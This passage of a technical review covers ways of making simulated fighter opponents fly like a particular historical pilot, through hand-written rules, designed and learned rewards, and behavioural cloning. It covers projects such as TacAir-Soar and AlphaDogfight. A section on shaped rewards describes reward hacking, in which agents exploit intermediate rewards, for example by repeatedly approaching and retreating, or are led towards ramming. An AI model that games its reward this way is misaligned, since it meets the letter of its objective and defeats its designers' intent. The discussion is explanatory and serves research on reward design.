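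When the opponent is a copy of a historical pilot, testing may lead experts to remove his style. Toubman, following Petty (2003), distinguishes doctrinal behaviour, which follows a force's handbook; non-doctrinal behaviour, which departs from the handbook but which a human could produce; and non-human behaviour, such as impossibly fast reactions. For ordinary training, non-doctrinal behaviour is a fault. But a pilot's personal habits may well be non-doctrinal, so an expert who checks the copy against the handbook could correct the habits that made him recognisable. The training specialist may also object to an opponent who leaves 30% of neutral positions, since trainees then get less practice.

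### Writing the press-or-disengage habit as rules

Toubman defines a behaviour rule as an if-then statement that links an observation to an action. For the pilot who presses the attack in 70% of neutral positions, a programmer might write:

- If no enemy is in sight, patrol between two points.
- If an enemy is in sight and neither aircraft has the advantage, press the attack with probability 0.7 and otherwise disengage.
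- If fuel is low, fly home.

The second and third rules can apply at the same time, so the programmer has to decide which takes precedence. Random draws cause a worse problem if the program checks its rules ten times a second and draws again each time. The chance that all ten draws favour attacking is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the aircraft would almost certainly switch between attacking and fleeing within a second.

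A *finite-state machine* avoids this. The aircraft is always in exactly one state, and it stays there until a stated condition moves it to another:

| State | What the aircraft does | When it changes state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Flies between two points | Meets an enemy in a neutral position: draws once, then goes to Press (70%) or Disengage (30%) |
| Press | Turns towards the enemy and attacks | Enemy gone: Patrol. Fuel low: Disengage |
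| Disengage | Dives away towards friendly lines | Enemy out of sight: Patrol |

*Rapid Adaptation of Air Combat Behaviour* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2016) shows that a programmer can express a state machine either as a diagram or as rules that first check the current state. The Royal Netherlands Air Force used Smart Bandits, a tool in which experts build these machines by dragging and dropping.

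The table is still ambiguous, because "He pressed about 70% of the time" could mean that the pilot attacked in 70% of neutral positions or that he accepted 70% of the fights on offer. The programmer might not think to ask which the expert meant. A simulated pilot who disengages and then meets the same enemy in another neutral position draws again, so the chance that he attacks in at least one of two such meetings is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. This is correct under the first meaning. Under the second, the simulated pilot is far too aggressive and needs to remember his first decision.

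A *behaviour transition network* extends the state machine by letting a state contain its own network. Press could contain separate steps for gaining height, getting behind the enemy, closing in and firing a short burst. A condition on fuel in the outer network could interrupt any of those steps. A designer could then give two pilots different versions of Press without changing the rest of the program.

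### Two large American projects

TacAir-Soar, a program of the late 1990s, had more than 5,000 rules. They ran in Soar, a general architecture that breaks large goals into smaller ones, using some rules to propose goals or actions and others to choose between them. TacAir-Soar could fly most of the missions that American forces flew in fixed-wing aircraft. In 1997 it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War, a 48-hour simulated exercise. Its rules described how trained pilots in general should carry out a mission, rather than how any particular pilot flew.

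The US Air Force Research Laboratory later sponsored eight firms to build opponents for pilot training. It called the programme the Not-So-Grand Challenge because the budget was modest, according to Aptima's *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training*. Aptima, which led the work, hoped for opponents as skilled as human pilots and harder to exploit than existing computer-generated forces. Most of the firms built their agents largely by hand.

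The laboratory flew the agents in 72 scenarios. According to Freeman (2019), developers could vary the weapons, fuel and starting positions, and their agents fought unusually responsive simulated opponents. The test system also measured the agents' behaviour automatically. Until then, developers had looked for faults by watching their agents fly, but Freeman calls them unreliable observers because they are not air combat experts. A programmer watching a copy of a historical pilot would have the same problem.

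The results were uneven, with one agent, labelled E, scoring from 13% to 100% on tactical effects. One would expect this range if the agent's rules covered some situations well and others badly, but the scores alone can't show that this was the reason.

The firms built their agents to win, not to teach or to reproduce anyone's mistakes. Aptima's *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees* describes a later project in which a separate program would handle the teaching by choosing the scenario and agent a trainee should face next.

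One of the eight architectures did include something like a style. Its explicit personality parameters for risk tolerance and threat perception let a designer make an agent bolder or more nervous without rewriting its tactics.

To see what this adds to a plain 70% draw, suppose a program estimates how much more often pressing would win than disengaging. It adds a normally distributed random error to represent the pilot's uncertain view of the threat, and presses if the result exceeds a threshold representing his caution. In the pilot's old aircraft, the true difference is 0.10. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of about 0.05 makes him press 70% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.3, a threshold of about −0.06 also gives 70%.

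In the slower aircraft from the previous section, the difference is 0.30. The first version presses 99% of the time and the second 88%, while the plain draw still presses 70%, as the habitual pilot did. All three fit the neutral positions recorded in the old aircraft, so an expert would have to choose between them on other grounds, though personality parameters at least give him something to adjust.

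### Letting a program choose among the rules

*Dynamic scripting* leaves the writing of rules to experts and uses reinforcement learning to choose among them. Spronck and colleagues introduced it for video games in 2006, and Toubman applied it to air combat. Each rule in a database has a weight, and learning proceeds in three steps:

1. The program draws a fixed number of rules to form a script. The chance of drawing a rule is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
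2. The script controls an aircraft in a simulated fight.
3. A reward function scores the fight, and the program raises or lowers the weights of the rules it used. The total stays constant, so any weight that one rule loses goes to the others.

The program never edits a rule or adds a new one, so experts can still read everything the aircraft might do. Toubman and colleagues point out that the behaviour can only be as good or as bad as the knowledge in the rules.

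Learning is a problem when the aim is to copy a particular style. A designer could write two versions of the rule for a neutral position, giving "press" a weight of 70 and "disengage" a weight of 30. Before any learning, the program would choose between them for each fight with the right odds. But pressing wins more often, so a reward for winning would tend to shift weight towards it and gradually erase the habit of sometimes disengaging.

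Toubman tested whether experts would accept generated opponents in place of hand-written ones. The baseline was four teams of four aircraft, controlled by state machines that professionals had written for use in training. For each team, Toubman generated a counterpart that started in the same formation.

In early trials, aircraft that used plain scripts looked erratic. An aircraft attacking one opponent while under attack from another would switch between attack and defence as small movements triggered different rules. This sometimes worked well against simulated opponents, but it didn't look human. Toubman therefore changed the method to produce state machines. The database held the states of the hand-written machines plus variants, such as a turn of 90 degrees in the opposite direction. Each generated team learned over 80 simulated fights, 40 against each of two opposing formations, with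 a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Toubman then kept only the highest-weighted version of each state, which would turn a pilot who presses the attack 70% of the time into one who always does.

Sixteen serving Dutch F-16 pilots and one former pilot flew against the eight teams in a simulator, without knowing which team was which. Five weapons instructors from another base then each watched ten recordings and filled in a nine-item questionnaire. They rated how often something happened for the first eight items, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and how much they agreed with the last item, also from 1 to 5.

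| What the opponents did | Hand-written | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the pilots change their tactical plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | Equivalent |
| Made them change their instructions for using missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | Equivalent |
| Came close enough to affect their tactics | 3.18 | 3.92 | Generated higher |
| Kept them from firing without threat | 2.26 | 2.71 | Undecided |
| Reacted to their positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | Equivalent |
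| Reacted to the zone their missiles could reach | 2.75 | 3.33 | Generated higher |
| Flew in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | Equivalent |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent |
| Tested their combat skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent |

An ordinary statistical test can fail to find a difference because there are too few ratings. Toubman instead used an equivalence test, in which two averages are presumed to differ by at least a certain margin unless the ratings provide enough evidence against this. On the six items that passed, the margin was between 0.59 and 0.94 points, which is large for a five-point scale. Toubman concludes that the generated opponents were valid for training "to a moderate extent".

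The two sets of opponents shared most of their parts, so the study mainly shows that recombining good rules did not make the opponents worse. One instructor found some of the generated teams' manoeuvres interesting for training but unrealistic, because they brought no clear tactical advantage. The hand-written teams were also a modest standard, since the instructors thought they behaved intelligently only "sometimes". The study did not assess whether an opponent flew like a particular pilot.

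### Named aces in a 1990 game

The flight simulator *Red Baron* (1990) gave famous First World War pilots their own behaviour. Its designer, Damon Slye, writes in the *Red Baron Manual* that his team researched each ace's strengths, weaknesses and preferred manoeuvres. An ace could be an excellent flyer but only an average shot, or the reverse. The simulated Manfred von Richthofen never loops, because the real one believed loops had no place in combat. Werner Voss, a very acrobatic pilot, uses many different manoeuvres.

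Richthofen's habit of never looping is easy to program by hand. The programmer only has to leave the loop off his list of manoeuvres, and doesn't need an infinitely negative reward to rule it out.

The designers wrote errors into the ordinary pilots too. Novices often freeze and fly straight on when an enemy gets behind them. The *Red Baron Manual* adds that they take impossible shots and never use a manoeuvre in combat, while regular pilots occasionally try a few simple ones. These errors belong to types of pilot, but the same approach would work for one man's documented error.

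Smith writes in *PC Pilot*, a guide to flight simulators, that the original game had nineteen aces and an add-on disk had five more. Smith also writes that the game accurately reflects the aces' strengths and weaknesses, but this is one writer's impression, not the result of a blind test.

Some pilots of the period also left written rules. Oswald Boelcke, the German ace who recruited Richthofen, wrote eight, which the manual reprints. According to them, a pilot should secure an advantage before attacking, carry through any attack he starts, fire only at close range and, over enemy lines, never forget his line of retreat. A programmer could use these rules almost as they stand, but they can conflict. A pilot whose attack is taking him deeper into enemy territory may have to choose between finishing it and keeping his way home open, and Boelcke's list does not rank the rules.

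Pilots also broke their own rules. Smith relates that Richthofen died chasing an opponent at low altitude over enemy-held ground, against the habits that had kept him alive. A copy programmed from Boelcke's list would probably have turned back. Smith also writes that Richthofen was never the same after a head wound the year before, so a copy of him may need separate rules for before and after the wound.

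### Habits that experts can and cannot put into words

Rules work best for habits that somebody noticed and wrote down. A programmer can implement "he never looped" from one sentence in a memoir, though that sentence would be useless as training data. If a historian objects to something the simulated pilot does, the programmer can find the rule responsible, show which combat report it came from and change it without affecting much else, which isn't possible with a trained neural network.

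But experts know a great deal that they can't put into words, as Mannor found when he asked one to describe combat manoeuvres. Toubman had the same difficulty with the questionnaire, which four former instructor pilots helped to draft. They tried to define observable incidents that would mark an opponent's behaviour as good or bad, but couldn't find satisfactory ones, so the final version asked raters how often each behaviour occurred and left the rest to their judgement. Some of the instructors who used it said they relied on gut feeling. If experts can recognise good flying but can't define it, they will probably find it at least as hard to define what distinguishes one pilot's flying from another's.

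Rules also work poorly in situations that none of them clearly covers. Toubman cites a 1990 study by McMahon in which a neural network trained on examples correctly classified 36 of 38 combat situations. It was right 2.5 times as often as a system of expert rules, and Toubman attributes this to the network's ability to generalise from noisy or incomplete information. A pilot's view of a fight is usually both noisy and incomplete. A rule that begins "if neither aircraft has the advantage" also needs an exact definition of advantage, although the pilot whose knowledge it encodes never had one.

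The effort of writing rules matters less for a historical pilot than for a training opponent. Toubman cites an estimate that developers reuse only 10–15% of behaviour models, partly because real forces keep adopting new tactics and equipment. The tactics and equipment of a 1917 pilot won't change, so his model won't go out of date, though it may need corrections when someone finds another letter or combat report.

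Predictability is harder to judge, because real pilots were predictable in some ways. Toubman warns that trainees get bored with predictable opponents, or learn to exploit the program instead of practising what the exercise should teach. Adding random choices helps only if their probabilities come from evidence about the pilot, since otherwise they replace one invented habit with another. If museum visitors notice that a simulated ace always breaks left, they have learned something true about him if his squadron mates described the same habit, but not if the program merely lacks a rule for breaking right.

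## Fighter opponents trained with designed reward functions

Mannor, an electrical engineer at the Technion, tried designed rewards and several other methods in a project he presented in 2011. His slides end with a list of unsolved problems.

### Mannor's attempts

Mannor began with a reward of plus one for winning a fight and minus one for losing it. The agent observed positions, speeds, fuel, weapons and the sun's position. It trained against copies of itself and against a human player, but never beat even a moderately good opponent. A fight lasted 30 to 60 seconds, and a single reward at the end gives almost no information about which of the many control movements decided it, a difficulty researchers call the *credit assignment problem*.

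Programming the behaviour by hand was no easier, and Mannor found it very hard to reach a good standard that way.

He then asked an expert to put values on positions, from full advantage through equality to full disadvantage, so that the agent could always choose the action leading to the most valuable position. The agent trembled and its flying needed smoothing, probably because tiny changes in position kept reversing the order of two almost equally good actions. Mannor also needed a formula to extend the expert's values to every other position, and he found its features unnatural. He added constraints from recorded fights but still judged the method inadequate.

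*Policy gradient* methods don't use such values. They adjust the policy's numerical parameters a little at a time in whatever direction raises the expected reward. Mannor had some success with isolated manoeuvres, but a whole fight needs a complex policy, and he found it tricky to decide what its parameters should be.

Finally, he had an expert supply rewards during the fight, but these were hard to make consistent. He doesn't explain on his slide how randomisation and risk aversion contributed, though either could easily cause such a problem.

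Suppose a pilot presses the attack in 70% of neutral positions, and an expert gives an agent +1 when it does what the expert thinks the pilot would have done that day, and −1 otherwise. In the same neutral position, pressing then earns +1 on 70% of days and −1 on the rest, an average of +0.4, while disengaging averages −0.4. An agent that learns from these scores will always press.

Risk aversion causes a different conflict. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −L and an escape scores 0, an agent with a chance p of winning attacks when p − (1 − p)L is above zero. Suppose the expert approves of an attack with a 55% chance of winning when the pilot is fresh, but disapproves of one with a 65% chance just after the pilot has had a narrow escape. No single value of L fits both judgements, because the first requires L to be below 1.22 and the second requires it to be above 1.86. The designer could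 let L depend on the pilot's state of mind, but would then need to know how his caution changes.

Mannor proposed combining everything a pilot could offer, including recordings, fights against the agent, advice on what to do and explanations of what went wrong. He thought the main challenge was deciding which manoeuvre to start, when to start it and with what parameters.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

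Nine years later, agents trained to win could beat expert pilots in simulation. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight teams to build agents for one-on-one dogfights between simulated F-16s. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*.

In the simulated dogfights described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree-wide cone in front of the attacker's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3000 − d)/2500, so an opponent in the cone took five times as much damage per second at 500 feet as at 2,500. An aircraft also lost if it flew below 1,000 feet. The simulator's built-in reward counted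 only damage dealt.

An untrained agent may never get an opponent into the cone, and so never receive a reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues, whose agent was Lockheed Martin's entry, therefore used *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. They trained three policies, each with its own reward and suited to a different part of the fight, and then a fourth that chose between them. The three policies adjusted the controls 50 times per simulated second. Training included an entropy bonus, but any randomness it left in the flying was unrelated to a pilot's habits.

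The organisers supplied opponents for the teams to train against. DeMay and colleagues produced the strongest of these by *self-play*, in which an agent fights stored copies of its earlier versions, and fights the better ones more often. Once the agent wins often enough, its current version is added to the stored copies and training continues. They also used a *curriculum*, a series of tasks that starts easy and gradually approaches the real one.

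Heron Systems, which was not one of the usual defence contractors, won the contest with an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning. The agent beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4 in the final. It then won 5–0 against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger, who flew with a virtual reality headset. Lockheed's agent had also beaten a graduate of the course 5–0, in a separate match.

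DeMay and colleagues attribute much of Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. Most of the fights against Banger ended as the aircraft first met. He survived these early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the agent's plane of flight. American training rules generally forbid close head-on gun attacks because of the danger of collision, so pilots have little chance to practise this style. The agent also received exact information about its opponent's position and movement, which no pilot has.

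A penalty for passing too close would probably have made Heron's agent look more human. But an agent penalised for passing within 500 feet can learn to pass at 501 feet, while a pilot who fears a collision leaves a margin that depends on how well he can see the other aircraft.

DARPA's larger Air Combat Evolution programme then moved such agents from the simulator to real aircraft. Pope and colleagues report that the programme ended in a live exercise with full-scale aircraft. In 2023, learned agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, against a crewed F-16.

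In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) made it easier for people to fly against learned opponents by connecting their agents to a simulator that defence organisations already use. They trained one policy to attack, one to get behind the enemy and one to flee, along with a commander policy that chooses between them. Against enemies that used the first three policies in a 40/40/20 mix, these agents won 80% of ten-against-ten battles. They plan to improve realism with imitation learning and feedback from real pilots.

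### Shaped rewards and their side effects

DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages behaviour that the designer didn't intend or that goes against the spirit of the game. Exploiting a reward in this way is called *reward hacking*.

*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) describes a reward with five terms for an unmanned fighter. One term subtracts 0.0001 times the distance to the enemy, so that the agent closes in quickly. Another subtracts the angle by which its aim is off. The final reward is for shooting the enemy down with a missile, and the agent gets none of it for a kill by ramming. Without that exception, the terms for closing in and aiming at the enemy would naturally lead to a collision.

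Agents can also collect an intermediate reward indefinitely. Suppose a designer gives one point for every 100 metres the agent closes on its opponent and deducts nothing when it retreats. An agent that closes from 1,000 metres to 500 and then backs off, repeating this ten times, earns 50 points without attacking.

In *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Källström and Heintz avoid this by rewarding the previous distance to the target minus the present one. Each retreat then cancels the reward gained by the approach, and the total depends only on the aircraft's starting and final distances from the target. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping of this kind leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so such a term is safe but can't give an agent a style. To change how the trained agent flies, a designer has to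 use terms that change the optimal policy, and these are the terms an agent can exploit.

A curriculum can reduce the need for shaping. In another task, Källström and Heintz had two aircraft visit three locations as fast as possible, with 50 points for each visit and a loss of one point per second. Agents that trained only on the full search area, with a radius of 20 km, made no visible progress and averaged −587. Agents trained with the best curriculum, which began with a radius of 5 km, averaged −146. A curriculum helps with Mannor's first problem, the rare reward, without adding assumptions about how a pilot should fly.

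### Rewarding good shots instead of lucky ones

Even a correct reward for winning can teach an agent the wrong behaviour, because a missile fired from a good position may miss and one fired from a bad position may hit. In *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) therefore rewarded their agents for a missile's chance of hitting instead of for the hit.

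In the simulation, a missile's kill probability was 1 − d/80, where d was the distance it had flown in kilometres. The reward for the first missile to arrive was its kill probability. The reward for each later missile was its kill probability multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the rewards already given. If the first missile has flown 20 km and the second 40 km, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Their sum, 0.875, is the probability that at least one missile hits, if the hits are independent.

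Two learning aircraft fought one enemy that followed scripted tactics. Toubman and colleagues compared the new reward with two others:

- The binary reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
- The domain-knowledge reward gave three quarters of its weight to winning, and an eighth each to the duration of the fight and the use of missiles.

Once learning had levelled off, the agents trained with the new reward performed 10% to 19.4% better than those trained with the other two, depending on the enemy's tactics. On average, agents trained with the domain-knowledge reward did worse than those trained with the binary one.

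Toubman and colleagues note that all three rewards aim at optimal behaviour, which is easier to quantify than realistic behaviour. When copying a particular pilot, removing luck from the reward could be a mistake. A pilot who once hit an enemy from much too far away may have kept trying such shots for months, and a reward based on the true odds of a hit would remove that habit from the copy.

### Opponents with adjustable priorities

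Källström and Heintz interviewed experienced pilots about what they would want from learning agents. One use was a set of varied opponents that an instructor could adapt to the trainee. To provide this, the designer keeps a separate value for each objective and combines them in a weighted sum:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the expected total reward for objective i, and wᵢ is its weight.

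Their test was an air strike, not a dogfight. One aircraft attacked a defended target while a second followed and jammed the defenders' radar. At every step, the reward was

r = θ · r_time + (1 − θ) · r_safe + r_target

The time term was −1 per second. The safety term rewarded close formation and correct alignment of the jammer, and the target term was the shaping reward for approaching. Before each training flight, the program drew θ at random between 0.2 and 0.8 and gave it to the agents. They learned to fly with any value in that range, so a user could change their priorities afterwards without retraining them.

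In one example flight, the agents with θ = 0.2 lined up before entering the defended area and took 179 seconds. With θ = 0.8, they entered before lining up properly and took 141 seconds. Over 1,000 simulations, the average safety score fell from −358 at θ = 0.2 to −400 at 0.5 and −485 at 0.8, though scores varied widely between flights.

These averages change smoothly, but the choice in any one situation can flip. Suppose our pilot cares about winning and about coming home, with weights w and 1 − w. In a neutral position he can press the attack, disengage or make a brief probing attack:

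| Choice | Chance of winning | Chance of coming home | Score at w = 0.59 | Score at w = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.682 | 0.678 |
| Disengage | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.685 | 0.676 |
| Probe | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.671 | 0.665 |

In this position, the agent always disengages at a weight of 0.59 and always presses the attack at 0.61, so an instructor who made that small change would reverse its behaviour.

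No choice of weight in the reward function makes the agent probe. But a pilot ordered to accept no more than a 15% risk in any fight would probe, because pressing exceeds that limit and probing wins more often than disengaging. To reproduce this pilot's behaviour, the designer would have to add the risk limit separately.

Adjustable weights can produce the pilot's 70/30 split. If the program draws w evenly between 0.54 and 0.74 before each fight, 70% of the draws fall above 0.60, where the agent presses. This describes a man whose appetite for risk varies from day to day, which is more believable than one who tosses a coin. It also implies that he would always press in the slower aircraft, where disengaging wins only 30% of the time. If the chances of coming home stay the same, the break-even weight there drops to about 0.33, which is below every weight in the range. But the range came from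 his record, and without the 70% a designer would have no reason to prefer it to any other.

Källström (2020), in *Adaptive Agent-Based Simulation for Individualized Training*, suggests learning a user's priorities from demonstrations. Users then don't have to choose numbers for those priorities, but they do need examples of the flying they want.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

Experts may find it easier to choose between two flights than to score either one. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, build a reward from such choices in the form of a *reward tree*, a branching set of if-then rules that a person can read. The method has four stages:

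1. It finds a score for each flight such that flights which win more comparisons score higher, using the same formula for preferences as T-REX.
2. It spreads each flight's score evenly over its steps. A tree sorts the steps into groups, called leaves, and each leaf's reward is the average for the steps in it.
3. It grows the tree by adding whichever rule, such as "altitude below 50", most reduces the number of wrongly predicted choices.
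4. It removes rules that contribute too little.

For example, suppose two flights each last ten steps, and the first scores 3 and the second 1. Each step is then worth 0.3 in the first flight and 0.1 in the second. If a leaf contains four steps from the first flight and two from the second, its reward is (4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1)/6, or about 0.23. An agent then trains on the tree's rewards and produces new flights for comparison, and the process repeats.

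Bewley and colleagues tested this on following another jet's path, chasing an erratic jet and approaching a runway. The preferences came from a hidden formula instead of pilots. It scored each flight, and the one with the higher total counted as preferred. In the chase, the formula penalised being too close to or too far from the other jet, losing sight of it and rolling, with a large extra penalty for flying too low. Bewley and colleagues write that collecting this much data from real pilots would have been costly and hard to organise.

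The resulting trees were readable, with about 20 leaves, and they worked nearly as well as neural networks. On a scale where 0 matches an agent trained directly on the hidden formula and 1 matches random flying, the median results after 1,000 comparisons were:

| Task | Reward tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Chase | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Land | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Performance held up until about 20% of the answers were wrong. These results are encouraging, but a formula is easier to learn from than a real instructor. It applies the same standard to every flight, and here it used only quantities from the list of 30 available to the tree. A real instructor might judge by something outside the list, or change his mind within a few hours about what matters.

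Bewley and colleagues also spent several hours designing the formulas, and they cite the difficulty and apparent arbitrariness of this work as a reason to learn rewards instead. In an earlier paper on the method, *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and colleagues warn that hand-written rewards can specify too little, too much or the wrong thing.

As with T-REX, a historian could judge flights by how closely they resemble the pilot's. A readable tree would suit this well, since the historian could inspect its rules and object to any of them. But the comparisons probably wouldn't capture the pilot's 70/30 split. A historian who knows that the pilot usually pressed will pick the pressing flight nearly every time, which would show that pressing is typical but not how typical. Comparing sets of ten flights would help, because the historian could prefer a set with seven attacks to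 one with ten. The method would then need a reward for whole sets of flights instead of one for each step.

### Rewarding agreement with a recording

In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) base the reward directly on a pilot's flying. They work for Turkish Aerospace and want to build a training aid for its Hurjet jet trainer. The company's test pilots flew a loop, a barrel roll, an Immelmann turn (a half loop followed by a half roll) and other manoeuvres once each in a simulator. Each recording gives a target roll, heading, speed and flight-path angle (the angle of climb or descent) for every moment of the manoeuvre.

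For a scaled error e, the agent earns 1 − e/(1 + e). A perfect match earns 1, an error of 1 earns 0.5 and an error of 3 earns 0.25. Increasing the error from 0 to 1 lowers the reward by 0.5, while increasing it from 9 to 10 lowers it by less than 0.01, so the reward mainly encourages precision near the target. The total is a weighted average over the four quantities, with a penalty for sudden changes in the controls.

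The second version replaces the recording with reference values worked out by hand. For a loop, the flight-path angle starts at zero and rises steadily while the wings stay level. Agents learned both versions well, but those trained on the handcrafted one flew more smoothly, which Cilan and colleagues say made them seem "less human-like". Some of what they call noise in the recordings may be the pilot's own corrections, which would be part of his style. The penalty on sudden control changes could remove some of these corrections even when the agent follows a real recording.

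Cilan and colleagues show the agreement in plots but don't report an average tracking error, so readers can't compare the two versions numerically or tell whether the agent matches one pilot closely enough to distinguish him from another. The only error figures in the text are cut-offs that ended some training flights early if the flight-path angle was off by more than 30 degrees, or roll and heading by more than 60. The researchers dropped these limits because they made no difference.

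The agent is more flexible than a replay. It practised each manoeuvre from different headings and can fly several in a row, starting each from wherever the last one ended. With extra training, it can also stretch or shorten a loop. But its targets are set by elapsed time and don't depend on an enemy. A dogfighter built this way would perform the pilot's Immelmann turn well but would not have learned when he would have used it. Mannor's slides describe this problem as the main challenge.

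### Whether a subtle enough reward would do

These rewards may have been too crude, and in theory a designer could reproduce almost any pilot with enough terms and careful weights. Rewarding the logarithms of the pilot's action probabilities, with a matching entropy bonus, would reproduce those probabilities, but the designer would have to know them already.

The designer would add reward terms one habit at a time. If the pilot tends to break left, the designer might give 0.05 for each left break when a win is worth 1. The agent can then earn as much as a win by breaking left twenty times. Rewarding only the first break in each pass would stop this, but the designer would then have to define a pass. The size of the bonus also determines when the agent abandons the habit. It breaks right if breaking left would lower its chance of winning by more than five percentage points, whereas a real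 pilot might keep the habit however much it lowered the chance of winning, or lose it as soon as he or she was frightened.

Adding terms to a reward function doesn't necessarily give more control. The Dutch domain-knowledge reward did worse than one based only on winning or losing. Cilan and colleagues found that agents with different reward weights could fly equally well after a thorough search for the best training settings, which could take a week.

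A designer who keeps adjusting the reward weights until the agent matches the pilot's record is doing inverse reinforcement learning by hand, and faces the same ambiguity about which reward function correctly explains the behaviour. The style then comes from the record and is only stored in the reward function.

Designed rewards are still useful for the parts of a style that follow from aims, such as caution, and a separate rule could reproduce the pilot's 70%. A designer could train one policy to press and another to disengage, each with a suitable reward, and write a rule that picks the first in 70% of neutral positions. The agent would learn how to carry out each choice, but the designer would still have to get that percentage from an expert or from the pilot's record.

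## Flying learned from recordings of pilots

Behavioural cloning learns from recordings of the pilot's flights, without handwritten rules or a designed reward. It uses supervised learning, the technique that also trains programs to label photographs. Each recorded moment becomes an example that pairs the situation with the pilot's control movement. The algorithm looks for a rule that matches the pilot's movements as often as possible, and that rule then controls the aircraft.

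### Learning to Fly

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues built the first flying clones in *Learning to Fly* (1992). They changed a flight simulator to log what a person did at the controls. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn back to the left, line up with the runway, descend and land.

*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the earlier experiment in detail. Pilots used a mouse as the control stick and keys to change the thrust and flaps. One flight produced up to 1,000 control actions, and the complete logs held about 90,000. The simulator added an entry whenever a control changed, and paired the new setting with the situation some time earlier, because a pilot takes at least a second to respond to something sudden. That delay was an estimate, since the log did not record what the pilot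 was responding to.

A learning program called C4.5 then built decision trees from the logs. Each of the flight plan's seven stages needed separate trees for the elevator (which raises or lowers the nose), the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps, making 28 trees for one pilot. The rule in one pilot's elevator tree for take-off was to pull back hard once the aircraft was moving and stop when the nose was more than 4 degrees up. Because of the delay, the nose usually ended at about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's own angle.

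The trees were not linked, but they could still work together. In a left turn, the roller tree banked the aircraft, and the elevator tree responded to the bank by pulling the nose up.

Sammut and colleagues built a separate autopilot for each person, because people can fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot may hold a steady height by adjusting the throttle, which is the preferred method, and another by repeatedly moving the nose up and down. If the logs had been mixed, the throttle tree could have learned from the first pilot and the elevator tree from the second, and the autopilot might have corrected every loss of height twice. C4.5 also needed the control settings divided into a few labelled ranges, such as "gentle" or "strong", and the researchers chose these ranges separately for each pilot to reflect how he flew.

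To keep the trees readable, the researchers pruned each tree until it could no longer control the aircraft, then kept the smallest version that still worked. The resulting autopilots could fly the whole flight plan from take-off to landing, with some handwritten code that determined which stage the flight had reached.

The clones were also brittle. Bain and Sammut explain that such a clone has no representation of what its actions are for, and can fail entirely in a situation outside the recordings. A decision tree that learned to bank left at a certain position doesn't encode the goal of reaching the runway, so it provides no other way to get there.

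### The clean-up effect

The clones flew very smoothly. A recording of a human pilot includes lapses of attention, the corrections that follow them and inconsistencies, and pruning the decision trees removed much of this. Donald Michie and colleagues had already found this clean-up effect in 1990, and chess programs trained on human games show it too. Some of the clones' smoothness probably came from the autopilot, which set each control to the average of several recent outputs.

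This effect is useful for building a good autopilot, but it can erase a particular pilot's style. Suppose a pilot attacks in 70% of neutral positions. If a branch of the tree ends with seven recorded attacks and three escapes, the usual rule is to choose the majority action, so the clone always attacks. The tree still contains both counts, so a programmer could instead have the clone choose at random, with a 70% chance of attacking.

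Averaging is more harmful when the model predicts a number. Suppose the pilot escapes by banking 60 degrees to the left in 70% of cases and 60 degrees to the right in the rest. A model trained to minimise its squared error predicts the average, 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 60 = 24 degrees to the left. The pilot never made such a gentle turn in this position, and it would probably get him shot down. A model that gives a probability for each bank angle can avoid this error.

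Clean-up mostly removes errors that vary. If the pilot always opens fire at 400 metres, which is much too far, the clone will too. If he opens fire anywhere between 200 and 600 metres depending on his nerves, a model that averages these distances will always fire at 400, and a trainee can learn to rely on a regularity the pilot never had.

In *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) removed bad flying before training. They recorded 25 amateurs flying three manoeuvres in Microsoft Flight Simulator X: 162 Immelmann turns, 153 split-S manoeuvres (a half roll followed by a half loop downwards) and 157 half Cuban eights. They scored each attempt on its geometry, such as how closely a half loop matched half a circle. They then trained some neural networks on all the attempts and others on only the best 90%, 75% or 60%.

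Leaving the worst attempts out of the training data generally helped. For the split-S, the best clone learned from the top 90% of attempts, and four of its five test flights scored among the best quarter of the human attempts. For the half Cuban eight, the clone with the best scores learned from the top 60%, but it would only begin the manoeuvre at close to 200 knots, even though the volunteers had been told that 140 was enough.

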